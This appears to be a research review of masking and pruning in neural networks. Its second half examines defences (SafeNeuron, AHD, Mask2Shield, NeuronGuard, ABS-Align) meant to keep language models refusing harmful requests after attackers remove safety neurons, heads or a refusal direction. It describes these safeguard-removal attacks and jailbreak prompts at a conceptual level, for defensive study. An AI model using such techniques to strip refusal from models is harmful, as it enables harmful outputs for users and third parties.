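How much a score improves on random choice depends heavily on which score is used. Ameen and Vadera silenced about 10% of the heads in seven language models, and the table gives the percentage increase in perplexity. The last column is for a method that temporarily silences candidate heads, keeping those it has already chosen silenced, and measures the loss on small batches.

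| Model | Random | Smallest weights | Gradient score | Tested removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 159 | 862 | 13 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 14 | 95 | 8 | 0.9 |
| OPT-125M | 21 | 8 | 6 | 0.4 |
| OPT-350M | 12 | 58 | 13 | −1.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 259 | 106 | 23 | 7.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 538 | 890 | 210 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66 | 35 | 302 | 11.2 |

Removing the heads with the smallest weights was worse than random removal in four of the seven models. The gradient score, which is closely related to the gate derivative, was better than random removal in five. Testing each removal was best or nearly best in every model, probably in part because it can detect when a backup head has become necessary after the method silenced the main one.

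The two studies disagree about GPT-2. Choosing small heads was much better than choosing at random in one study and much worse in the other. They used different texts and measured head size differently. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used only a head's query weights, while Ameen and Vadera averaged over all its weights. Chance also affects the results, since the increase for GPT-2 had a standard deviation of 203 percentage points over five random selections, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka used a single random seed. In *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), removing a random 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity by only 34%, and when less than about 12% were removed, random choice sometimes beat the proposed score.

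Larger models are also sensitive to the choice of score. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026), removing half the heads of OPT-6.7B gave a perplexity of 152 with one score and 2,034 with another.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports the clearest gap between switching off chosen heads and switching off random ones. They froze GPT-2 XL's weights and trained a gate for each head, with a penalty for every head left on. This switched off 729 of 1,200 heads and improved perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.1 to 9.2. Switching off 729 random heads instead raised it to 146.8. Part of the improvement is probably due to the gates fitting the model to Wikipedia, since they were trained on other text from the same collection.

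#### Effects on attention

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that removing any one of the heads that do this most strongly hardly affected accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. Removing a quarter of the heads on this basis lowered Gemma-3-12B's average accuracy on eight tests from 71.6% to 69.4%. Choosing the heads by weight size instead lowered it to 54.6%.

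After Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 70% of GPT-2's heads by size, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 42% to 10%. This average includes the removed heads, which spread their attention evenly over the text because their weights are zero, though it no longer affects the output. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the remaining heads spread their attention more thinly.

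Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the spread of attention by its entropy, which is 0 when a head attends to a single token and grows as attention spreads out. They counted only the remaining heads, and the average entropy per head in GPT-2 XL rose from 1.27 to 3.53 on passages the model had memorised. They argue that removing narrowly focused heads cannot explain this rise, because their method did not take entropy into account. That does not follow, because a method can tend to remove such heads without measuring their entropy, and sink heads are both narrowly focused and easy to remove.

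The totals do show, however, that the surviving heads' entropy rose. All 1,200 heads together had an entropy of 1,528 before the removal, and the 471 survivors alone had 1,664 afterwards. Entropy cannot be negative, so the survivors must have started at an average of 3.24 or less. They gained at least 0.29 on average, and the removal of the other heads may account for the rest of the rise in average entropy per head.

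#### Damage that perplexity hides

Removing neurons can reverse the effect of the attention heads that remain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested whether GPT-2 picks the right name in sentences such as one where John gives a drink to Mary. After they removed the 30% of neurons with the smallest weights, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, even though all 26 heads known to take part in the task were intact. One head that normally copies the right name now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong one. A model with a random 30% of its heads removed instead got 36.4% of the sentences right, although its perplexity was higher.

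A benchmark can also fail to detect that a model has lost an ability. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off the 729 heads in GPT-2 XL, its perplexity improved, but the number of memorised passages it reproduced from a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315. That loss was welcome because memorised text can expose private data, but a useful ability that the benchmark did not test could disappear in the same way.

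The remaining parts of a model can partly compensate for a removal, as GPT-2's backup heads do. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured this by comparing a model's output with what it would have been if the remaining parts had not responded. When half of the eligible heads were masked, including many of those most important for retrieving information from the text, larger models compensated less. When the masked heads were chosen at random, compensation was close to zero on average, with no clear trend.

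### Is a soft mask gentler than a hard one?

A gate near 0 hardly differs from removal in the forward pass. In the earlier two-weight example, *a* was 0.9, *b* was 0 and the target was 1. A gate of 0.01 on *a* leaves an error of 0.991 and a gate of 0 leaves an error of 1, so the pressure on *b* to take over is practically the same.

The softer gate, at 0.01, can do more harm to what the unit has learned than a gate of exactly 0. At 0, a receives no gradient and stays at 0.9. At 0.01, a receives a small gradient, which Adam turns into a full-sized step. By the time the output reaches the target, b has risen to 0.98 and a has more than doubled, to 1.88. Plain gradient descent would have moved a only to 0.91.

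Soft masks make pruning gradual. The rest of the network can adjust while a gate falls from 1 to 0, and the small gradient that still passes through the gate can show that the unit should be restored. Both advantages depend on how the gate's value changes during training, and P3B and transportation pruning still end with hard masks and permanent deletion.

Hardness and permanence are separate properties, and all four combinations exist.

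| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 or 1) | HeadMask silences a head for one batch | Structured pruning deletes a unit |
| Graded | A gate of 0.25 during part of training | Halving a unit's outgoing weights for good, as in early dropout |

A hard temporary mask is fully reversible if nothing else changes the unit's weights. A permanent graded change may leave the unit working but with less influence. Soft filter pruning falls between masking and structured pruning, because the filter can return, but without its old weights.

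## Does silencing important units make others take over their function?

A language model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on so few units that anyone with the weights may be able to switch it off. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons could restore 90% of its safety performance. Refusal is therefore a good test of whether masking spreads a function to other units. If other units take over refusal while the main ones are masked during training, the model should still refuse when someone silences the main ones later.

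### Four training designs

Four methods from 2025 and 2026 try to spread refusal this way. They differ in what they do to the important units and which weights they train.

| Method | Important units during training | Weights that receive updates |
|---|---|---|
| SafeNeuron | Frozen but still active | All except those of the frozen neurons |
| AHD | Each attention head has a 50% chance of being silent on harmful requests | All, but a silent head learns only from harmless requests in that step |
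| Mask2Shield | A fixed set of neurons is silent on harmful requests | All, but the silent neurons learn almost only from harmless requests |
| NeuronGuard | A set of neurons, re-selected every 200 steps, is silent in one of two passes on harmful requests | Small corrections added to the original weights |

#### SafeNeuron

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNeuron*, freeze the neurons they identify as important for safety and train the rest of the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example pairs a request with a preferred response, here a refusal, and a rejected one, here a harmful answer. The loss is

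loss = −log sigmoid(β × (c − r))

Here c is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred response's probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy of the original. r is the same quantity for the rejected response, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, and the refusal (the preferred response) has become twice as likely and the harmful answer (the rejected one) half as likely, then c − r is 1.39 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

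The frozen neurons still contribute to every pass, so other units don't have to replace them, just as *b* had little to learn in the two-weight example when *a* was protected. Freezing has a better chance of getting other units to learn the function under DPO than in that example, because DPO has no fixed target. Both c and r start at 0 however reliably the model already refuses, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows. With the safety neurons frozen, any widening of that gap has to come from other weights.

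Researchers at NC State froze safety-critical components for the opposite purpose, to keep a model safe while it adapted to a new task.

#### AHD

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, apply dropout to whole attention heads and call the method AHD. They first record the model's own responses to 256 harmful requests and to a set of harmless ones. They then train the model to reproduce these responses:

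loss = 0.2 × average of −log p(response) on harmful requests, with random heads silent
+ 0.8 × average of −log p(response) on harmless requests, with all heads on

Here p is the probability the model gives the recorded response. Each head is silenced with probability one half, and dropout's usual rescaling doubles the outputs of the others. If no heads were silenced, the first term would usually start small, because the model already tends to produce these responses.

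#### Mask2Shield

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, choose a set of neurons, around 1% of the total, and silence them whenever the model trains on a harmful request. Each update combines one harmful request with one harmless request:

loss = 5 × refusal loss (harmful request, chosen neurons silent)
+ 0.5 × KL(original model, trained model) (harmless request, all neurons on)

The refusal loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a safe refusal. The KL term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages it from refusing everything.

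Every weight stays trainable. The chosen neurons are silent for the first 50 tokens of the refusal, so those tokens produce no gradient for the neurons' own weights. The harmless pass can still change these weights. It contributes nothing to the first update, because the two models are identical at that point and the divergence between them is at its minimum. Ying and colleagues go through 600 pairs of requests four times, for a total of 2,400 updates.

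#### NeuronGuard

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, build the masking into fine-tuning for some other task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The loss has four terms:

loss = task loss
+ refusal loss (all neurons on)
+ refusal loss (chosen neurons silent)
+ KL(output with chosen neurons silent, output with all neurons on)

The last three terms use harmful requests. Unlike the KL term in Mask2Shield, the one here penalises any change that silencing causes in the response to a harmful request. Every 200 steps, the method chooses a new 5% of the neurons in each layer to silence. Gao and colleagues expect this to spread refusal gradually, because the method should then choose and silence the neurons that take over the function.

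Training uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only a small correction added to them. The chosen neurons' corrections receive no gradient from the silenced pass, but they do receive gradients from the task pass and the normal refusal pass.

Progress on the task can undo progress on refusal. When the gradients of the two conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random and removes the part that opposes the other:

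new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / g₂ · g₂) × g₂

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose there are only two weights, with a task gradient of (2, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Correcting the task gradient gives (1.5, 1.5), whose dot product with the safety gradient is 0. A small step along the corrected gradient no longer works against refusal.

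### Does silencing work better than freezing?

Ying and colleagues compared the two on ten models. They selected the important neurons again in each trained model, removed them, and sent the model 313 harmful requests. The attack selected neurons by a different method from the training mask, so a model could not pass just by working without the neurons silenced in training. A separate model, Llama Guard, judged whether each response was harmful.

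The table shows how many of the 313 requests succeeded in nine of the models. The DPO and SafeNeuron figures come from SafeNeuron's own experiments.

| Model | Original | DPO without freezing | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 175 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 203 | 151 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 265 | 131 | 114 | 4 |
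| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 142 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 1 |
| Average | 256 | 147 | 90 | 14 |

The tenth model, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, went from 80 to 36 with Mask2Shield. Across all ten models, the counts fell from a range of 80–279 to a range of 1–44. SafeNeuron's figure for the DeepSeek model is 270, far above the 80 that Ying and colleagues measured on the original model. Safety training is unlikely to have made the model that much worse, so the two sets of measurements may not be fully comparable.

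Freezing seems to help, but most of SafeNeuron's improvement occurs without it. On average, DPO alone prevented 109 successful attacks, and adding freezing prevented another 57. This comparison assumes both versions used the same preference data. Freezing made the largest difference on Qwen2.5-14B and none on Gemma.

Part of the reason may be that DPO spreads its changes widely anyway. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four language models and found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from shifts in activity across all the neurons between the attention layers. Ordinary DPO can therefore leave a model less dependent on a few neurons, so the effect of freezing should be measured against a model trained with ordinary DPO, not against the model before DPO.

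Strengthening the safety neurons did little against this attack. With SN-Tune, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, an average of 234 attacks succeeded on the same nine models. If training strengthens refusal in the units that an attacker removes, removing them also removes the added strength.

#### Which part of Mask2Shield matters?

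Ying and colleagues retrained three of the models with parts of the method changed. The random mask silenced as many neurons as the selected one.

| Successful attacks out of 313 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 253 | 260 | 236 |
| Same training, no mask | 220 | 225 | 120 |
| Random mask | 209 | 217 | 103 |
| Selected mask | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Selected mask, no KL term | 0 | 4 | 1 |

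This is the best evidence in any of the four studies that silencing important units matters. The third and fourth rows use the same training data and silence the same number of neurons, differing only in which neurons they silence. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, that difference reduced the count from 209 to 2. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) found the same pattern on a different model with a related method, ABS-Align. The average harmfulness score after an attack was 0.52 without a mask, 0.50 with a random mask and 0.23 with a selected one.

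The even lower attack count in the last row can mislead. The models never used refusal phrases in their answers to school maths problems with the KL term, but did so in 27 to 73 of 100 answers without it.

#### Losses in capability

Mask2Shield made some models worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gemma's accuracy fell from 33.2% to 26.5%, about four times the standard error of the difference. Phi-4 fell from 90.2% to 88.3%, only about one and a half times the standard error. The two smaller Llama models lost 2 points each, while three of the four Qwen models gained between 2.5 and 5.8 points.

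The two models whose scores clearly fell with Mask2Shield did better with SafeNeuron. Gemma scored 31.9%, and Phi-4 rose to 92.8%. SafeNeuron also allowed slightly fewer attacks on Gemma, so it outperformed Mask2Shield on both measures for that model.

Chen and colleagues found a possible cause of such losses. The neurons that matter most for safety overlap considerably with those that matter for helpfulness, although the two functions depend on different activity in them. Mask2Shield silences these neurons only on harmful requests, but the weights that change to compensate are also used to answer harmless ones.

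### Why does random dropping help in AHD?

A random mask had little effect in Mask2Shield, but AHD relies on random masks and reports large gains. Chao Huang and colleagues tested four chat models against four automated methods for writing jailbreak prompts. The share of harmful responses fell from 38–100% to 0–2% on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen. Qwen2 stayed more vulnerable, with rates falling from 75–100% to 0.7–21%.

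They also silenced the heads that mattered most for refusal, up to about 200 of the roughly 800 to 1,000 heads in each model. In the original models, silencing a moderate number produced many harmful responses. After AHD, the share of harmful responses rose much more gradually. They chose the heads anew for each request and separately for the trained model, so the experiment does test whether a small group still controls refusal.

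The gains came with little damage elsewhere. The largest drop across seven capability tests was 2.5 points, and the refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking requests changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction.

The difference is most likely due to how much the random masks silence. Mask2Shield's random mask covered about 1% of the neurons, so by chance it included only about 1% of the important ones. Nearly all the neurons that supported refusal stayed on, so the refusal loss barely rose and other units got little training signal to take over. AHD silences half of all heads. If refusal depended on eight heads, all eight would be on in only one pass out of 256. Almost every pass therefore silences some of the important heads, and the combination changes from pass to pass.

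HeadMask's results fit this explanation, since its random masks covered only one eighth of the heads and did little to even out their importance. Random masking can probably replace selection if it removes enough of the network, but it then also disturbs everything else the network does.

Chao Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate 20 times that of Mask2Shield and made ten passes through the data instead of four. The optimisers differ, so the learning rates are not directly comparable, but AHD could have changed its models much more.

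It is also uncertain how much of AHD's gain comes from dropping heads. Chao Huang and colleagues compare AHD only with the untouched models and report no run with the same training and all heads on. They mention that dropout rates of 10% and 30% could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of capability, but they don't report how well those models resisted attacks. One of NeuronGuard's control runs shows that refusal training without a mask can make a model more resistant to jailbreak prompts, so AHD's results on prompts are weaker evidence for redistribution than its results with silenced heads.

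Two missing experiments would settle most of this: AHD with no heads silent, and Mask2Shield with a random half of the neurons silent.

### Does the silenced set need to change during training?

NeuronGuard re-selects its neurons because a set chosen at the start may go out of date. Gao and colleagues tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An attack that removes important neurons succeeded on 81% to 89% of requests in the undefended models, 21% to 28% with SafeNeuron, and 2% to 4% with NeuronGuard. Five kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded on up to 41% of requests without a defense and on at most 1% with NeuronGuard.

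The effect on the fine-tuning task was usually small. Accuracy at judging film reviews fell by 1 to 3 points. The largest loss was on maths problems, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 65% to 58%.

Re-selecting more often made the model more robust to the removal of neurons. The figures below are for Llama.

| Steps between selections | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
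| Task accuracy | 88% | 90% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Training time in seconds | 2,628 | 1,427 | 829 | 673 | 619 |

When the set stayed fixed, the attack succeeded 29% of the time. The table above isolates the effect of re-selection, but this run does not because it also used SafeNeuron's selection method instead of NeuronGuard's.

Mask2Shield, however, never re-selects, and on five of its ten models the attack succeeded on fewer than 2% of requests, so re-selection isn't always necessary. One difference is that Mask2Shield trains all the weights and has no other task to learn. NeuronGuard trains a small correction while the task keeps changing the network, so its selection may go out of date sooner.

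#### An unexplained result

The controls for NeuronGuard do not agree well with those for Mask2Shield. Gao and colleagues trained Llama with parts of the method left out.

| Training | Success of neuron removal | Success of jailbreak prompts | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% | 15–35% | 93% |
| Refusal training, nothing silenced | 71% | 7–11% | 92% |
| Silencing, but no KL term | 78% | 9–13% | 89% |
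| All terms, but no correction of conflicting gradients | 80% | 10–15% | 59% |
| Full method | 4% | 0–1% | 92% |

Silencing the important neurons did not help unless the KL term was also present. Gao and colleagues conclude that every component is necessary, but they do not explain why silencing alone fails. In Mask2Shield, by contrast, silencing greatly reduced the number of successful attacks even without a KL term.

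The run without the correction for conflicting gradients is also strange. Accuracy and robustness were both poor, with accuracy not far above guessing on this two-way choice. If the safety terms had simply outweighed the task, accuracy would have fallen but robustness would have risen, so this looks more like unstable training than a tradeoff. The run without the KL term could have had the same problem, since Gao and colleagues introduced that term partly to prevent unstable training. If so, the table is weaker evidence about silencing than it seems.

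#### The guarantee and its assumptions

Gao and colleagues also prove that, under five assumptions, NeuronGuard lowers an upper limit on the success rate of attacks on neurons:

1. A simple classifier can largely tell harmful from harmless requests by the activity in a layer, and the chosen set covers at least some minimum share of the true safety neurons.
2. The attacker changes only true safety neurons, by a limited total amount, and cannot affect those in the chosen set.
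3. A small change in a layer's activity changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of its size.
4. On harmful requests, the average KL divergence between the outputs with and without the chosen neurons is at most η.
5. Each remaining safety neuron gives the attacker an independent chance α of success.

A single success is enough for the attacker. With s safety neurons in a layer, and a share ρ of them in the chosen set, the chance of at least one success is

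without NeuronGuard: 1 − (1 − α)^s

with NeuronGuard: 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − ρ) × s)

For example, if 100 safety neurons each carry a 1% chance, the attacker's overall chance is 63%. If the chosen set covers 80 of them, that chance falls to 18%. The theorem then requires η to be at most half the square of the difference between these two chances, or about 0.10.

The proof has a serious gap. It assumes that the chosen neurons are still silent during the attack, so the attacker cannot target them. But these neurons are silent only during training. They are active again in the released model, where an attacker can remove them like any others, so the calculation describes a different model from the one people would use.

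The formula also conflicts with the idea of redistribution. It treats an attack as successful if any one safety neuron fails, so adding safety neurons makes success more likely. With 200 neurons instead of 100, the example's chance of a successful attack without the defense rises from 63% to 87%. In a model of redundancy, the attacker would have to defeat many neurons together. Finally, the theorem compares only upper limits, and reducing an upper limit does not necessarily reduce the actual success rate, so the case for NeuronGuard rests on its experiments.

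### Has refusal really spread?

None of the four studies directly measures how many units support refusal after training. They infer it from the failure of attacks that used to work, but an attack can fail for other reasons.

Removing units based on their individual scores may remove the wrong ones. Gong and colleagues proved that such scores can miss a dormant backup, so a model could depend on a small group of neurons that the usual selection methods overlook. An attacker who repeats the selection after each removal has a better chance of finding such a group.

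In a test of this kind, an attack with five rounds of selection and removal succeeded on 9% of requests against NeuronGuard, compared with 42% against SafeNeuron and 83% with no defence. Ying and colleagues tested four models trained with Mask2Shield against another attack that works in rounds. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for the original models.

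One of these four models, Gemma 2, scored unusually high on a different scale, which runs from 0 for a harmless response to 1 for a fully harmful one. Its average was 0.26 before any neurons were removed, compared with 0.006 for the original model, and it stayed at 0.26 through all five rounds. Since almost none of its responses counted as harmful in the other tests, the scoring model may have scored an unusual style of refusal as partly harmful. Even so, the training changed how Gemma responds without an attack.

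An attack can also fail because the damaged model no longer writes sensible text. To check for this, Ying and colleagues took Llama-3.2-1B after Mask2Shield training and removed more and more neurons, starting with those most associated with refusal.

| Share of neurons removed | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, top-ranked neurons removed | 1 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
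| Harmful responses, random neurons removed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Valid responses, top-ranked neurons removed | 313 | 313 | 313 | 213 | 0 |

The results at 2% are the most informative, because every response was still valid and only 11 of 313 were harmful. Random removal produced 2 harmful responses, so refusal probably still depends somewhat more on the top-ranked neurons than on others. At 10%, no response was valid, yet 16 were labelled harmful, so the judge evidently makes mistakes on broken text. Without a matching series for the original model, we can't tell how much flatter the curve has become.

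Chao Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in the original Qwen model. The share of responses in which it claimed not to understand the request rose from zero with 50 heads silenced to 46% with 200 silenced. A judge would count these responses as harmless, although they show confusion rather than a working refusal.

A model that refuses too readily would also pass these tests, as Mask2Shield did without its KL term. Of the three methods that silence units, only AHD was run on a test made to detect over-refusal. Ying and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in answers to maths problems, which hardly resemble harmful requests, and Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks. Neither check would detect a model that refuses harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

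Even so, some redistribution is the most plausible explanation for Mask2Shield's results. The random and selected masks differed only in which neurons were silent, and neither version produced refusals on the maths problems. A general increase in caution would not easily explain a difference of 209 to 2. It is less clear how widely refusal has spread, since a few extra groups of neurons could defeat the attacks these studies tried.

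The results also do not show that the refusals would survive further training. Ying and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who retrains the model. NeuronGuard preserves refusal while a model learns a harmless task, but its safety terms are active throughout, and Gao and colleagues do not fine-tune the model again without them. Spreading a function over more units protects it against the loss of a few, but fine-tuning on harmful examples can change all of them at once, and it undid much of SEAL's protection. Refusal may therefore be just as easy to train away even when it no longer depends on a few neurons.

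All these methods use hard masks. Mask2Shield and NeuronGuard set a neuron's gate to 0 or leave it at 1, AHD sets a head's gate to 0 or 2, and SafeNeuron freezes neurons completely without changing their output. A gate of 0.25 might not have the same effect, because the suppressed units could compensate for it during training, as *a* did in the two-weight example.

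## What happens when the mask is lifted?

Lifting a mask returns a unit to normal operation. If the mask acted only on gradients, the network's output stays the same at that moment. If the mask reduced the unit's output, the network's output can change suddenly, because the rest of the network has learned to work without that unit.

The two-weight network shows both outcomes. Its output is a + b, the target is 1, and training with the mask starts from a = 0.9 and b = 0. The last column gives the weights after further training without a mask, using small steps of plain gradient descent.

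| Mask during training | a and b at lifting | Output after lifting | a and b after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient mask of 0.1 on a | 0.91 and 0.09 | 1 | 0.91 and 0.09 |
| Gate of 0, a keeps its weight | 0.9 and 1 | 1.9 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Gate of 0.25, a keeps learning | 1.08 and 0.73 | 1.81 | 0.68 and 0.32 |
| a erased, then restored at 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

Further training removes the overshoot but also weakens the backup. In the second row, b can fully replace a when the mask comes off, but after further training it covers only 0.55 of the target. If a stays frozen during that training, b falls to 0.1. The backup would not weaken this way in a network whose output saturates, because the excess would cause no error.

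In the third row, a has grown during training, so it is stronger when the mask is lifted than it was before. In real networks, a silenced unit can also learn from passes in which it is active, as the neurons in Mask2Shield do on harmless requests. This changes its stored weights, which makes the effect of lifting the mask harder to predict.

### Lifting a gradient mask

A gradient mask protects a unit only while the mask is on. Suppose the target in the first row later changes from 1 to 2. If the mask is still on, a rises by 0.09 and b by 0.91. If the mask has been lifted, each rises by 0.5.

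Under Adam, a newly unmasked unit can change faster than the others for a while, as a silenced unit does when its gate reopens. If the mask multiplied a steady gradient by 0.1 before the gradient entered Adam's averages, the unit's updates grow to 5.2 times their normal size 17 steps after the mask is removed, and are still three times their normal size after 100 steps. Restarting the optimiser or applying the mask to the update Adam computes, instead of to the gradient, avoids this.

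The closest evidence from language models is the soft shield in SEAL++, which was off during the later fine-tuning on harmful examples and hardly helped against it. This fits the idea that protection ends when the mask is lifted, although that shield was a penalty in the loss rather than a mask.

### Dense-sparse-dense training

Lifting a mask was already part of a training method in 2016. Han, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *DSD*, proposed dense-sparse-dense training to make networks more accurate:

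1. Train the network normally.
2. Set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, usually 25% to 50% of them, and train the rest.
3. Let the zeroed weights learn again from zero, and train the whole network at a lower learning rate.

The method masks individual unimportant weights. When the mask is lifted, they return at zero, so the output does not change suddenly, but anything they had learned is lost. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each of four networks misclassified.

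| Network | Original | After step 2 | After step 3 | Longer ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.1 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| VGG-16 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 23.6 |

Longer ordinary training gave between 31% and 84% of the same improvement. Even this comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the ordinary training used much lower learning rates. For VGG-16 the rate was 0.0000001, compared with 0.0001 in step 2.

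A fairer test used equal learning rates and 16 runs of each method on CIFAR-10. The error fell from 8.26% to 7.97% with further ordinary training and to 7.89% with dense-sparse-dense training. The 0.08-point difference is far too large to be explained by variation between runs, but it is only about a fifth of the total improvement from dense-sparse-dense training.

A speech recogniser trained with a mask that was later lifted had a word error rate of 32.2% on one test set and 27.9% on another, compared with 33.6% and 28.0% for one trained equally long without a mask. Restoring masked weights can therefore leave a network slightly better off. These results do not show what happens when important units return with their old weights, especially if no training follows.

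### ABS-Align

ABS-Align does exactly that with the neurons behind refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko designed it to make a model's refusals survive the loss of these neurons. The method works as follows:

1. Rank neurons by how much their activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, and take about the top 5% in each layer as safety neurons.
2. Freeze all the safety neurons.
3. Silence the most important fifth of them, and train the rest of the model with DPO to prefer refusals to harmful answers.
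4. After every 200 training steps, silence the next most important fifth.
5. When training ends, restore all the safety neurons with their stored weights.

Freezing matters for the neurons due to be silenced later because they are still active, and training could otherwise strengthen refusal in them instead of building it elsewhere. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko silence the most important neurons first because the model would still refuse reliably without the less important ones, so it would have little to learn. They avoid silencing the whole set at once because that removes most of the model's refusals and weakens its other abilities, so recovery might need more data and time.

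The training set has 1,000 safety examples. In another 1,000 examples, the request is harmless, and DPO trains the model to prefer its own normal answer over a stock refusal. According to the main description, all four models train on these harmless examples, but the appendix mentions them only for the two Llama models. Including them lengthens training from 1,000 steps to 2,000. All the safety neurons are silent for the last 200 steps of the shorter run and the last 1,200 of the longer one.

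The restored network gets no further training. The restored neurons have the same weights as before, but the layers around them have changed, so their inputs may have changed too.

#### Results on four models

The attack scores in the next table run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Each cell gives the result for the original model, then for the restored one. The first two attacks select safety neurons again in the trained model and remove them. One uses ABS-Align's own selection method, and the other uses a different method. The third attack removes a single direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusal.

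| Model | Neurons removed, same selection method | Neurons removed, different method | Refusal direction removed | Success of reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

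Every score fell, including those for attacks unlike anything in training. The first column is a strict measure because each request is scored by its worst response across five rounds of removal. Tripling the number of rounds raised the trained models' scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

The protection is far from complete on the two weaker models. With the different selection method, Qwen still scored 0.44 and Llama-3.2-3B 0.37. These two were also trained at the highest learning rates, at least ten times those of the others, so the gap may be due to the training settings as much as the models.

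Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report scores only for the restored models. Without scores from just before step 5, it is unclear how much the old neurons add to refusal when they return, or whether the new mechanism produces most of it.

The changes on general tests, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | −3.7 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
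| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | −1.8 | −0.4 | −3.2 | +0.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | −2.3 | +2.3 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +9.1 | +14.3 | +13.8 | +11.8 |

The losses are mostly small, but not all of them are noise. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance would rarely produce a drop of 3.2 points. The large gains on TruthfulQA may have little to do with silencing. In nine of ten cases in the comparison by Ying and colleagues, models trained with DPO alone also scored 3 to 13 points higher on one version of this test than models trained with SN-Tune.

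### Does the order of silencing matter?

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared several schedules on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the four models. The table gives the attack score after removing neurons with the same selection method, and the percentage of harmless requests the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| What is silent during training | Attack score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons, silenced gradually (ABS-Align) | 0.23 | 4% |
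| All safety neurons from the start | 0.38 | 3% |
| All safety neurons at first, then gradually restored | 0.31 | 3% |
| A changing random 20% of the safety neurons | 0.41 | 2% |
| A changing random 40% | 0.32 | 4% |
| A changing random 60% | 0.31 | 4% |
| Random neurons, silenced gradually | 0.50 | 6% |
| Nothing | 0.52 | 7% |

The choice of neurons clearly matters here, since all six schedules that silenced safety neurons did better than both controls.

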